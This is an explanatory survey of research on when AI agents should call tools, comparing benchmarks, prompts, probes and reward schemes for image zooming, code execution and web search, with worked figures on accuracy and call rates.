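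Training can also make a model worse at recognizing when a tool won't help. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a small model learned from examples in which a request on a tool's topic always led to a call, and its irrelevance detection fell to 75.0%. Adding near misses, where the topic matches but the tool can't do the job, raised it to 89.6%, about where it had been before training.

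These labels are the same for every model and won't go out of date, since a body mass calculator will never give the area of a triangle. But they don't measure whether a model's tool calls match its own limits, and a model that never called a tool would score 100%. Irrelevance detection is a useful minimum requirement, but its scores are best read alongside scores on tasks where a tool call is right.

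### Telling a model to call less

Models also overuse tools that do fit the task. Zeng and colleagues gave leading models a code interpreter for school arithmetic. The models called it an average of 0.53 times per question on problems they could usually solve without it, and 0.58 times on problems they usually couldn't.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to make fewer calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested this with six open models on text-only tasks. The table shows the average effect of each instruction compared with a neutral one.

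| Method | Calls saved per easy task | Accuracy lost (points) | Calls saved per hard task | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| Tools are expensive, use them sparingly | 0.55 | 6.3 | 0.35 | 11.1 |
| Do not use tools | 0.72 | 18.1 | 0.69 | 41.4 |
| Probe (described below) | 0.66 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

The mildest instruction changed almost nothing. Asking models to use tools sparingly reduced their calls, including needed ones, and accuracy fell nearly three times as much per call avoided on hard tasks as on easy ones. The effect varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B made about one fewer call for every three hard tasks and lost almost no accuracy.

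The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations before it begins to answer to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the probe ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then start the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needs a tool. This avoided about as many calls as the request to use tools sparingly, but accuracy fell only a fifth as much.

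The models therefore seem to contain information about their limits that they don't use. Wu and colleagues similarly found that models' own judgements of whether they needed help did not consistently predict whether they called a tool. A low number of calls is not evidence of good judgement, since an instruction in the prompt can also keep the number low.

### Need as a written rule and as a reward

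Two teams have instead trained multimodal models to call tools selectively. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, start with a written rule. Their model, AutoTool, must state at the start of its reply whether it will use its zoom tool. It should zoom to pick out one object among many, or to check small or unclear details. It should not zoom if the question concerns the whole scene, the object is already clear, or zooming would add nothing useful.

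A human grader could apply this rule too, and it judges need in advance. But "already clear" still depends on who is looking.

During training, the model earns rewards for a correct answer and the right format, plus a reward for its choice of mode:

| Choice | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the zoom tool | 1 | −0.5 |
| Answers without it | 1 | 0 |

The training software multiplies this reward by a weight that favours whichever mode the model has used less. The weight starts at 1.2. If the model uses tools in 70% of its attempts, the weight falls to 1.0 for tool use and rises to 1.4 for answering without tools. This stops the model from settling on one mode too early. The software removes the adjustment near the end of training.

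The reward does not directly measure whether the model needed to zoom. When the two modes are in balance, a correct answer gets the same reward with or without a pointless zoom. The penalty applies to every wrong answer that follows a zoom, even if zooming was sensible. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, only from 90.1% to 89.5%.

Training without any tool accounts for about three-quarters of AutoTool's improvement on V\*, since it raised the same base model's score from 69.1% to 85.3%. AutoTool more clearly saved time, taking 25% to 45% less than DeepEyes on three benchmarks while being at least as accurate overall on each.

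Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, build need into the reward itself. Their model, Metis, attempts each training question 16 times. Every correct attempt earns an efficiency reward of

1 / (*T* + 1)

where *T* is the number of tool calls. A correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one and 0.33 with two, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The training software then compares each correct attempt only with the other correct attempts at the same question.

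If some attempts succeed without tools, this comparison favours them. If only attempts with tools succeed, it favours the ones with the fewest calls, and the model doesn't learn to avoid the tool. Whether a tool counts as needed therefore depends on what the model can currently do, as in AdaptMMBench, but that standard changes as the model learns.

Yan and colleagues keep this reward separate from the accuracy reward. They argue that if the two are added together, a large penalty for tool calls discourages necessary ones, while a small penalty has little effect compared with the differences in accuracy. The weight given to efficiency still affects accuracy when the rewards are separate. Metis scored 91.1% on V\* with a weight of 0.15, 88.7% with a weight of zero and 87.4% with a weight of 0.20.

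They also removed training examples that the base model solved without tools in all eight attempts. Many of these examples came from weaker models that had needed tools, and they would have taught a stronger model to call tools when it didn't need them.

In one comparison, the rate of tool use fell from 98% to 2%. Metis was also more accurate than its base model on every benchmark reported for both. When it calls tools this rarely, most of that improvement must come from better reasoning without them. The results are good evidence that many calls were unnecessary, but they don't show that the remaining calls are the right ones.

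### Sampling luck and lucky guesses

AdaptMMBench's labels have a weakness because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They found inconsistent results on only 2% of samples when the model answered without tools under slightly different prompts. But that check covers questions on which the model chose not to use a tool, and it may answer these most reliably.

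Thyme's results show that the labels shift. It answered about 42 more questions correctly when tools were available, but it used them on only 20 of its tool-required questions, so at least 22 of those questions must have gone from wrong to right without a tool.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, since many of the questions are multiple choice. Suppose a model needs a tool to read the relevant detail in 100 four-option questions, but not in another 100. It uses a tool on exactly the first 100, which is perfect judgement. In the tool-free run, it guesses about 25 of those correctly, so the benchmark counts those 25 calls as needless. The model's MCC is then 0.77 instead of 1.

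Repeated runs help, but the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. Zeng and colleagues ran each question eight times and called it simple if the model got it right in at least half of the runs. A model guessing among four options would pass that test 11% of the time. Cheng and colleagues required the model to succeed in all ten runs, which nearly eliminates lucky guesses. But a model would fail that test on 40% of the questions it gets right 95% of the time. Reporting how often the model succeeds unaided would be better than sorting every question into one of two groups.

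*Beacon* (2026) partly addresses whether a model needed a tool by checking whether it can solve the problem reliably without one. It also counts how often the model uses a tool and then gets an easy problem wrong, which separates harmful calls from wasteful ones.

Using the same tool-free runs to sort questions and to measure the effect of tools creates another bias. In Zeng and colleagues' arithmetic test, when leading models could use tools, their accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on simple questions and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on complex ones. Part of each change would appear even if the tools did nothing, because a question can be classed as simple after lucky answers or as complex after unlucky ones, and that luck won't repeat. Using a fresh set of tool-free runs as the baseline would remove this bias.

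A model may also fail without tools for reasons unrelated to its ability. In the same test, only 360 of 1,319 questions were labelled simple for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 1,092 for Llama 3.2 3B, a far weaker model. The most likely explanation is a fault in the test, such as software that didn't recognise the format of some answers. An evaluator who trusted the labels would conclude that Claude needed a calculator for most school arithmetic.

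### New models and single calls

Evaluators have to redo the labels for every new model. This takes only another tool-free run, but it makes scores harder to compare. GPT-5 used tools on 91% of its tool-required questions and 51% of the others. With the same rates but Gemini 3 Pro's proportion of tool-required questions, its MCC would have been 0.34 instead of 0.41. A new model can therefore score lower even if its judgement is just as good. Publishing the two rates alongside the MCC would make this visible.

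As models improve, questions that a tool can't help with also make up more of the tool-required group. Gemini answered about 132 questions incorrectly even when given the correct image, and most of these are probably among its 301 tool-required questions. A model would lose points for not zooming on such questions, even if it recognised that zooming wouldn't help. "Failed without tools" would be a more accurate label than "tool-required".

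Even a reliable label applies to a whole question rather than to each call. The coffee-shop question is labeled tool-required, so the needless zoom on the price list isn't penalized. *AdaVDR* (2026), which trains models to research questions about videos, applies the test to each call. A call is necessary if it finds useful information that the model can't recover when the call is bypassed. On one benchmark, training with this idea of need raised the share of necessary calls from 54.6% to 76.2%. This method is much more precise than a label for the whole question, but it requires a separate test for every call.

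## Whether the call changed the answer: a with-and-without study

A user shows a model a photo of street food and asks what material a glove in it is made of. The model writes a short Python program, runs it and answers. But the program only reloads the photo and displays it again without cropping or enlarging it, so the call reveals nothing new. Another model answers correctly on its first try with no tools.

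*With Tools or Because of Tools?*, which opens with this case, uses a run without tools to find out whether the answer changed when the model made a call. AdaptMMBench uses such a run to label how hard each question is for a model.

### The agents and the comparisons

The researchers studied two small open agents, both built on the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Thyme writes Python code to edit images and do calculations (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, *Thyme*, 2025). DeepEyesV2 also writes code and can search the web (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, *DeepEyesV2*, 2025).

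The 15 benchmarks fall into four groups: photographs of real scenes, text in images, charts, and mathematics. Each agent answered the questions twice, once with tools available and once with a prompt that forbade code and asked for reasoning in text.

The researchers also trained a text-only reasoner from the same base model. It takes images as input, but its training data contains no tool calls. A larger model produced that data by rewriting the tool calls in DeepEyesV2's training data as ordinary reasoning.

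DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly all of the roughly 28,000 questions, although Hong and colleagues had reported that training taught it to call tools selectively. Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, or about 3%. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Thyme quickly stopped writing needless code during the last stage of its training, which probably explains why it made so few calls.

Tools made no consistent difference to the overall scores. With tools, DeepEyesV2's score rose from 83.3% to 88.1% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, but fell from 43.1% to 37.8% on WeMath, a mathematics benchmark.

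### Four possible outcomes

For every question on which an agent called a tool, the researchers compared its answer with the one from the tool-free run.

| Outcome | With tools | Tool-free run | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both ways | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Repaired by the tool | Right | Wrong | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Broken by the tool | Wrong | Right | 9.4% | 4.0% |

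The net effect, the share of answers repaired minus the share broken, is −0.1 percentage points for DeepEyesV2 and +0.5 for Thyme (36 answers repaired and 32 broken). With the text-only reasoner as the comparison, it is −0.8 for DeepEyesV2 and +0.6 for Thyme.

A net effect near zero can hide larger effects that cancel out. DeepEyesV2's results vary a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Repaired | Broken | Net effect (points) |
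|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench (detailed photographs) | 19.3% | 10.9% | +8.4 |
| ChartQA | 8.8% | 3.8% | +5.0 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 13.9% | 10.8% | +3.1 |
| WeMath | 9.4% | 13.0% | −3.6 |
| OCRBench (text in images) | 1.3% | 6.5% | −5.2 |

A developer could use this table to decide where to allow tools. The base model already reads text from images well, so there are few wrong answers for a tool call to correct and more right answers that it could make wrong.

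The four outcomes don't show why a call failed to help. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, inspected 99 such failures by a Qwen2.5-VL model that they had trained to zoom. Wrong arguments were the most common cause, with the model cropping the wrong region in 52 cases. In 37 the crop showed the evidence but the model still answered wrongly, and in the other ten the detail was still too hard to make out.

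### Problems solved only with tools

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved in at least one of the two non-tool settings. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. The researchers conclude that tools did little to expand what the agents could solve.

These percentages overstate the overlap because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either the tool-free run or the text-only reasoner got it right. If only the tool-free run counts, DeepEyesV2's overlap is 52.3 / (52.3 + 9.3), or 85%. The overlap also varies by task. On MathVision, a hard mathematics benchmark, 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved went unsolved in both non-tool settings.

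Thyme's 96.0% is very weak evidence about tools, because it covers all of the agent's correct answers and Thyme gave most of them without making a call. The published percentages imply that only 609 of about 16,900 correct answers involved a call, and that about 680 problems were solved only when tools were available. Thyme had called a tool on at most 36 of those 680. The rest must have differed between the two runs for some other reason, such as the wording of the prompt or chance. It is fairer to count only the 609 correct answers with a call. The tool-free run also got 573 of those right, or 94%.

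Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by separating the changed answers by whether the model made a call, so an answer that improves without a call doesn't count as a success for the tool.

### Labelling what the output contributed

An answer can be right both ways even though the tool supplied useful evidence. The researchers therefore had a model judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, read each trajectory that contained a call and give it three labels:

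- **Was the output new?** It is novel, confirmatory or irrelevant, compared with what the model had already worked out.
- **Was it reliable?** It is correct, partly correct, or wrong or failed.
- **Was it used?** The model used it correctly, ignored it or misused it.

Software then uses the labels to assign each call one of four roles. A *genuine contribution* is novel, correct and correctly used. A *redundant confirmation* is at least partly correct but only confirms what the model already believed. A *failed or non-contributory* call returned something wrong or unusable, but the model did not misuse it. *Misuse or other* covers outputs that the model misused, useful new outputs that it ignored, and a few rare combinations of labels.

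In the glove example, the redisplayed photo can't count as a genuine contribution because, under the judge's instructions, showing the original image again without processing it is not new information.

The next table gives DeepEyesV2's roles in percent, calculated from the results for each benchmark.

| Task family | Genuine contribution | Redundant confirmation | Failed or non-contributory | Misuse or other |
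|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7 | 22 | 64 | 7 |
| Text in images | 6 | 64 | 28 | 2 |
| Charts | 16 | 57 | 27 | 1 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 48 | 8 | 4 |

Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of the problems labeled as genuine contributions, and Thyme solved 79.4%. The shares for all questions with a call were similar, at about 62% and 75%. The label therefore hardly helps to identify the problems that the agent couldn't solve without tools.

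For Thyme, the labels themselves are also questionable. The judge's instructions say that novel outputs "should be rare", yet it classed about 91% of Thyme's trajectories with calls as genuine contributions, including all 31 on the V\* test. Nine of those 31 ended in a wrong answer, and in four of the nine the tool-free run had been right. It seems unlikely that in all nine cases the tool's output was correct and informative and the model used it correctly.

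The judge's prompt may be partly responsible. It includes the final answer's score, with an instruction not to rely on it, and the published template has a place for the trajectory's text but not for images. If the judge didn't see the crops, it had to rely on the agent's description of them. People checked 40% of the labels and broadly agreed with them, but the researchers report no kappa or other measure of agreement.

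The judge also gives one set of labels to a whole trajectory, so in the coffee-shop example, the useful zoom on the sign and the mistaken zoom on the receipt would get the same labels.

### Keeping only the call or only its result

The researchers also tested which part of a call affects the answer. In the call-only run, they kept the agent's request, including its code, and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only run, they deleted the request and kept the result. In both runs, the agent wrote its final answer from the edited trajectory.

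The table shows the percentage of cases in which each run agreed with the ordinary run, meaning that both were right or both were wrong.

| Agent | Task family | Tool-free | Call only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | Photographs | 82.9 | 90.0 | 82.8 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Text in images | 90.7 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Charts | 83.3 | 90.8 | 85.8 |
| DeepEyesV2 | Mathematics | 76.8 | 82.9 | 77.7 |
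| Thyme | Photographs | 92.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Thyme | Text in images | 95.9 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Thyme | Charts | 93.0 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Thyme | Mathematics | 84.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

DeepEyesV2's behavior was closer to normal when it kept the request than when it kept the result. One likely reason is that writing a request makes the model work out where to look or what to calculate. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much information such text contains by giving Gemini 3 Flash 1,000 questions from DeepEyesV2's training data. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with the agent's first reasoning and crop code instead of the image.

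The results of tool calls still matter on some tasks. On MathVerse, DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2% normally and 48.0% without the results of its calls, a loss of about 166 problems. It scored only 40.2% with the results alone, but part of that drop may occur because a result without a call is unusual input for the model.

The researchers conclude that Thyme, in contrast, depends more on results than on calls, but the evidence is weak. Thyme called a tool on fewer than 1% of the mathematics questions, so there was nothing to edit on the rest. The result-only run still disagreed with the ordinary run on about 10% of the questions, so nearly all of those changes must have another cause, probably random variation between runs. The same applies to charts, where Thyme made only 16 calls. The clearest support comes from text in images, where the result-only run agreed with the ordinary run 99.0% of the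 time and the call-only run 96.5%.

Random variation also affects the four outcomes. If a tenth of an agent's mathematics answers can change without any change to a tool call, some of the answers counted as repaired or broken would have changed anyway. Running each setting several times would show how many. When the researchers repeated their evaluations, overall scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but individual answers can change in both directions and leave the overall score the same.

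### Does forbidding tools distort the comparison?

An agent trained to use tools may do badly without them because the situation is unfamiliar, as Thyme's results on MathVerse suggest. Its score fell from 47.3% to 41.6% in the tool-free run, a loss of more than 220 problems, but it had called a tool on only 48 problems in the ordinary run. Most of the fall must therefore come from the new prompt. This may also explain why Thyme's calls look so useful in mathematics, which accounts for 27 of its 36 repairs.

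This bias makes tools look better than they are, so it doesn't undermine the study's main conclusion. An opposite effect appears on WeMath, where DeepEyesV2 wrote about 60% more text when it couldn't use tools, and its score rose. The comparison is therefore between tool use and longer reasoning, which is a fair test of whether the agent needs tools but a poor measure of what a particular call added.

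A tool's apparent benefit also depends on how the evaluator forbids its use. Ma and colleagues compared a prompt that didn't mention the zoom tool with one that described it but didn't let the model use it. The second prompt gave lower accuracy than the first, by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL. With the tool, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2%, which was 8.2 points higher than with the first prompt and 21.2 points higher than with the second.

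Training a model without tools from the start avoids testing it in an unfamiliar condition. Ma and colleagues did this, and their models scored 64.4% and 67.8% without tools, almost the same as the 63.6% and 68.1% scored by models trained with them. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent trained and tested without a zoom tool scored 58.1%, 1.1 points below an agent trained with the tool that had stopped using it by the end of training. Practice with a tool may therefore help a model learn even if it later answers without it, though the difference is small.

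Shao and colleagues applied the same idea to the call-only run. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 of DeepEyesV2's examples. In both training and testing, one copy received the images that its calls returned, while the other received only a note that the image had been skipped. The copy without images averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, against 69.8% for the copy with them. This is good evidence that the call-only results aren't just due to the model being unfamiliar with missing images. But the base model averaged 73.9% by answering directly, so neither copy had learned to use tools well. An agent with better training might get more from the images.

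### Other agents and other tasks

Two agents are a small sample, and other agents do depend on what their tools return. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models, each with and without its zoom tool. They then replaced every crop the model requested with one from a random part of the same picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V\* for four of the models.

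| Model | No tools | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

Random crops hardly affected DeepEyes or Thyme, which fits the finding that Thyme gained little from its calls. But they severely reduced the performance of Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3, a model trained for long visual searches. These drops overstate how much the two models need their crops, since both did well without tools. They often identified a crop as wrong and kept requesting another until they reached the call limit. Even when Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy stayed well below normal.

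The same researchers also measured the effect of single calls on multiple-choice questions. Just before a call, they read off the probability that the model gives to each option and calculate a gap *g*, the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. They calculate it again after the requested crop and, separately, after a random crop:

visual evidence gain = *g*(requested crop) − *g*(random crop)

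If the gap is 0.7 after the requested crop and 0.3 after a random one, the gain is 0.4. The request is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the image the tool returns.

For DeepEyes, the gap on V\* rose by an average of 0.412 after a requested crop and 0.359 after a random one, so most of the rise came from making a call, whatever the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the rise came from what the requested crop showed. Measuring the gap before and after a call tests the call much more directly than comparing two whole runs, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

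Larger models may also benefit more, as GPT-5 did in AdaptMMBench.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of agents. All four task families in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* consist mainly of questions that a model can answer from the image. A web search can supply facts that are in neither the image nor the model's memory. In tests by Hong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 12.8% of the questions in the search benchmark MMSearch without a search tool and 52.2% with one. DeepEyesV2 reached 63.7%. The finding that tools add little should therefore not be extended to search.

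### When a confirming call is prudent

More than half of DeepEyesV2's calls were on questions it also answered correctly without tools, but some of those calls may still have been reasonable when judged in advance.

Whether checking makes sense depends on how often it repairs an answer and how often it breaks one. DeepEyesV2 got 38.3% of the questions wrong without tools, and using tools repaired 9.3 / 38.3, or 24%, of those. It got 61.7% right, and using tools broke 9.4 / 61.7, or 15%, of those. If *p* is the chance that the unaided answer is wrong, a call improves the odds when

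0.24 × *p* > 0.15 × (1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 39%. On these averages, DeepEyesV2 should have called a tool when it was quite unsure and otherwise answered directly. It called one almost every time.

The threshold is only a rough guide, because it assumes that calls repair and break answers at the same rates whether the model is confident or not. It also varies by task, and the same calculation gives about 8% for ChartQA and 43% for OCRBench. A check that is sensible on a chart may therefore be a bad idea when the model is reading plain text. To judge a confirming call fairly, a grader needs to know how unsure the model was before making it, and comparing the two final answers doesn't reveal that.

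## Judging search calls and their queries: WebWatcher, MFCL Vision and TAR

When a question depends on a photo, a model that searches the web with text has to describe the relevant part of the photo in its query, because the search engine doesn't receive the image. A grader then has to check whether the model identified what is in the photo correctly, as well as whether it searched for the right information.

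### What makes a query correct

In the coffee-shop example, suppose the sign reads "Marlow's Coffee" and the shop is in Leeds. The first query below is good, and each of the others has a different fault.

| Query | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Marlow's Coffee Leeds Sunday opening hours" | None |
| "coffee shop Sunday opening hours" | Doesn't name the shop |
| "Harlow's Coffee Leeds Sunday opening hours" | Names the wrong shop, because the model misread the sign |
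| "Marlow's Coffee Leeds" | Doesn't ask for the missing fact |
| "Marlow's Coffee Leeds Sunday hours", after the first query has returned the hours | Repeats an earlier search |

The misread name is the hardest of these to catch, because a grader who reads only the text will see nothing wrong. Repeated searches are easy to spot but aren't always a fault, since new wording may find better pages after the first search fails.

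If the model can't name the thing in the photo, it should usually search with the image before it searches with text. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, a method for training search agents, give their agents written rules for this choice:

- Use text search for facts the model may not reliably know, such as current events or specific statistics.
- Use image search when the question depends on identifying something in the picture that the model can't confidently recognise.
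- Answer directly when the question concerns colours, counting, positions or text in the image, or when common knowledge or reasoning is enough.

Under the same instructions, the model should write short keyword queries rather than full sentences. If it sends several, it should put the most important first and move from narrow to broad.

The two arguments of an image search call are an image index, such as "user_image 1", and a plain description of what the target looks like. The agent must "never guess the entity name" in the description. This is sensible because a wrong guess could lead the search to pages that seem to confirm it. The agents have no cropping tool, so the description is their only way to single out one object in a crowded photo.

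A grader can check most of these rules against the trajectory, but will find it harder to check whether the model could "confidently recognise" a building, because the trajectory shows this only if the model's output expressed uncertainty.

In an image search, the picture is part of the query, so a call with the right image index can still be a bad query if the photo is upside down. *Fix Before Search* (2026) tests whether models repair a flawed picture before searching with it. Its eight tools include one that rotates the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees and one that flips it.

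Models may also use image search too rarely. On *AGENTVISTA*, Su and colleagues found that all the models used it less than their other tools. Gemini and Claude models favoured text search, while the GPT-5 models favoured code. Visual misidentification was also the most common failure, so some of those text searches were probably about things the model had misidentified.

### WebWatcher: was the call reasonable?

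In *WebWatcher*, Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe an agent from Alibaba that researches questions about images. It can search with text or an image, open web pages, run code and extract text from pictures. To train it, they had GPT-4o write example trajectories and then judge whether their tool calls were reasonable.

The judge's prompt has three criteria:

- **Information non-redundancy**: the call doesn't request something that the conversation already contains or that the model could easily derive from it.
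- **Goal alignment**: the purpose and expected result of the call directly serve what the user wants.
- **Logical reasoning and accuracy**: the model's reasoning is clear and rests on evidence, without unfounded guesses or fabrications.

The judge returns A if the call meets all three and B otherwise. A single letter doesn't show which criterion failed.

Non-redundancy covers repeated searches and searches for something the user has already said. Whether it also covers facts visible in the picture is less clear. The prompt mentions earlier dialogue, the user's question and the assistant's answers, but not images, and its template has places only for the question and the model's text. If the judge isn't given the image, it can't tell whether a price on a pictured price list was legible.

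Under goal alignment, evaluators judge whether a call is needed by its expected result, not by what it returned. A vague query can pass because its purpose may still be right.

The ban on guessing is the best protection against a query that names the wrong entity. If the model writes that a stadium "probably" belongs to a particular university and then searches for that university as if the identification were certain, the judge can object. But a confident misreading looks the same in text as a correct observation, so the judge would need the photo to tell them apart.

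None of the criteria tests the arguments separately. According to the prompt's introduction, a reasonable call is precise and conforms to specifications, and the judge must also return B if there is "room for improvement". A query that leaves out the shop's name could therefore be accepted or rejected depending on how strict the judge is.

### Using the verdicts to choose training data

Geng and colleagues put the example trajectories through three filters. The first kept only those with a correct final answer. The second, a check by GPT-4o, was meant to remove those whose answers were right by luck. The third removed every trajectory with fewer than three tool calls. The final training set had 8,000 trajectories.

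WebWatcher doesn't report how many trajectories GPT-4o's check removed, or how well an agent trained without the check performs. It does show that the examples as a whole helped. An agent trained on them began reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with scores of 0.12, 0.30 and 0.45 on three benchmarks. Without them, the agent's scores stayed near zero for many steps, largely because its calls were badly formatted. Any correctly formatted examples could have given that benefit, so the result is little evidence of whether GPT-4o's check helped.

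The third filter also conflicts with the first criterion. The coffee-shop reference trajectory, with one zoom and one search, would be too short to keep, but adding two needless calls would make it long enough. Geng and colleagues wanted to encourage reasoning in several steps, but an agent trained with a minimum number of calls can also learn to make calls it doesn't need.

One of the finished agent's published successes includes calls that the judge should reject. The agent had to give the top row of a KenKen, a number puzzle that requires only the picture and some arithmetic, and its answer, 4312, was right. It first searched with the image and found general lessons on such puzzles. It then searched for a solution and opened a page that it described in its reasoning as "not truly about solving KenKen puzzles". Finally, it wrote code to check seven sums and products in its grid. All seven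 are wrong, but the recorded output marks six as correct.

A filter that checks only the final answer would keep this trajectory as a good example of tool use. To reject it for the right reasons, a judge would have to question the searches and redo the arithmetic.

### MFCL Vision: did the model misread the image or write a bad query?

*MFCL Vision*, a benchmark presented at a workshop in 2025, tests whether models can make correct tool calls based on images. Each of its 250 expert-verified tasks has a question, an image, an answer from the web and a record of how a person reasoned through the task. The images show places, events, media, sports and shopping. To answer the questions, the model must locate, identify, select or count something, or find out when something happened.

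The model has only one tool, a web search, so it never has to choose between tools. Any failure must come from reading the image, deciding whether to search, writing the query or using the results.

The benchmark also includes images that are cropped, resized or missing a colour channel (red, green or blue). These changes help to isolate perception. If a model answers correctly with the original photo but not with a smaller copy, it has probably failed to recognise what the copy shows, because the question and the ideal query are the same in both cases. Cropping isolates perception less well because it can remove the evidence altogether.

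The analysis of leading models' failures divides them into four types:

- **visual reasoning** errors
- **assumption bias**
- **keyword selection** errors
- **tool avoidance**, where the model doesn't search when it should

Evaluators can compare the model with the human record. If the person and the model identify the same stadium but the model searches for the wrong fact, the error is in the keywords. If they identify different stadiums, the model made its error in reading the image, before it wrote the query. Assumption bias is harder to assign to either step, since a model may assume something about the picture or about what the user wants.

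Software computes the score by checking whether the final answer exactly matches the expected one, without using these distinctions. Exact matching avoids the biases of a model judge but can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

Models differ greatly in how often they make each type of error. *Pix2Fact* (2026), a benchmark of questions about detailed photographs that require a web search, analysed the errors of models that could crop and search. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.5%, and most of its errors came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. In 63% of a Qwen model's errors, it never searched. In 87% of a Claude model's errors, it searched but didn't obtain the information it needed.

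The Qwen model needs to learn when to search. It is less clear how to improve the Claude model, because the analysis describes its searches as correct even though they failed. The search engine may have missed the right page, or a more specific query might have found it. Running a query written by a person through the same search engine would help show which explanation is right.

### TAR: a credit score for searching

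TAR (Tool-Attributed Regularization) uses the model's probabilities to estimate how much a search supported the answer. Xu and colleagues developed it because penalizing every search equally discourages useful searches as well as useless ones.

When a model writes a response, it assigns a probability to each token. After a correct response that used a search, the training software calculates these probabilities twice for the same final response:

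1. with the full trace, meaning the earlier reasoning, the search calls and their results
2. with only the user's question and images

In each case it averages the logarithms of the probabilities to get ℓ. The credit score *D* is then

*v* = ℓ(with trace) − ℓ(without trace)

*D* = 1 − e^(−*v*), limited to between 0 and 1

*D* is the proportion by which the typical token's probability falls when the trace is missing. If that probability is 0.80 with the trace and 0.60 without it, *D* is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25.

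A correct answer normally earns a reward of 1. If the model searched and *D* is below 0.15, the software subtracts the shortfall:

reward = 1 − max(0, 0.15 − *D*)

In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about a plane crash in 2025. The search supplies the city, date, aircraft and number of deaths, so *D* is 0.66 and the reward stays at 1. In another, the model searches before identifying a totem pole that it could have recognised from the image. *D* is 0.117, and the reward falls to 0.967. MMSearch-R1, an earlier method, would subtract 0.1 in both cases.

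The training method magnifies these small penalties. The software makes eight attempts at each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts are correct and four of them used a search. With a flat penalty of 0.1, the attempts that searched score −1 and the direct answers score +1. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same scores because the standard deviation shrinks with the penalty, so a developer can't weaken a flat penalty's effect just by making it smaller.

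The same arithmetic makes TAR's own penalty less gradual than it appears. If only one of eight correct attempts falls below the threshold of 0.15, its score is about −2.6 whether *D* is 0.14 or zero.

### Fewer searches with almost the same accuracy

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models and tested them on 4,236 questions from three benchmarks. The search rate is the percentage of questions on which the model searched at least once.

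| Training reward | 35B model: correct | 35B model: search rate | 9B model: correct | 9B model: search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.67 | 67.00 | 48.68 | 64.14 |
| Correct answers only | 55.22 | 95.54 | 53.28 | 98.70 |
| MMSearch-R1 | 53.68 | 45.30 | 49.88 | 44.97 |
| TAR | 55.62 | 75.92 | 53.23 | 78.97 |

Compared with rewarding only correct answers, TAR lowered the search rate from over 95% to between 76% and 79%, and average accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. A small loss of accuracy is possible, because the sample of questions gives a margin of error of about one point either way and each result comes from a single training run.

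The best evidence that the skipped searches were unnecessary comes from the 836 questions on which the 9B model searched after ordinary training but not after TAR. It answered 48 of them correctly only after TAR and 52 only after ordinary training. For the 35B model, the figures were 53 and 49.

Some of the skipped searches were redundant, because the prompts in two groups of tasks already contained web pages or extracts from them. Models trained only for correct answers still searched on at least 92% of these questions, and TAR reduced that rate to between 48% and 61%. On the open-ended search tasks, the search rate stayed above 96%.

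The number of calls fell by about 14% to 15%, less than the search rate did. Nearly all of the reduction was in image searches, which fell by more than a quarter, while text searches fell by only 2% to 3%. TAR therefore mainly trained the models to skip image searches for pictures they could already interpret.

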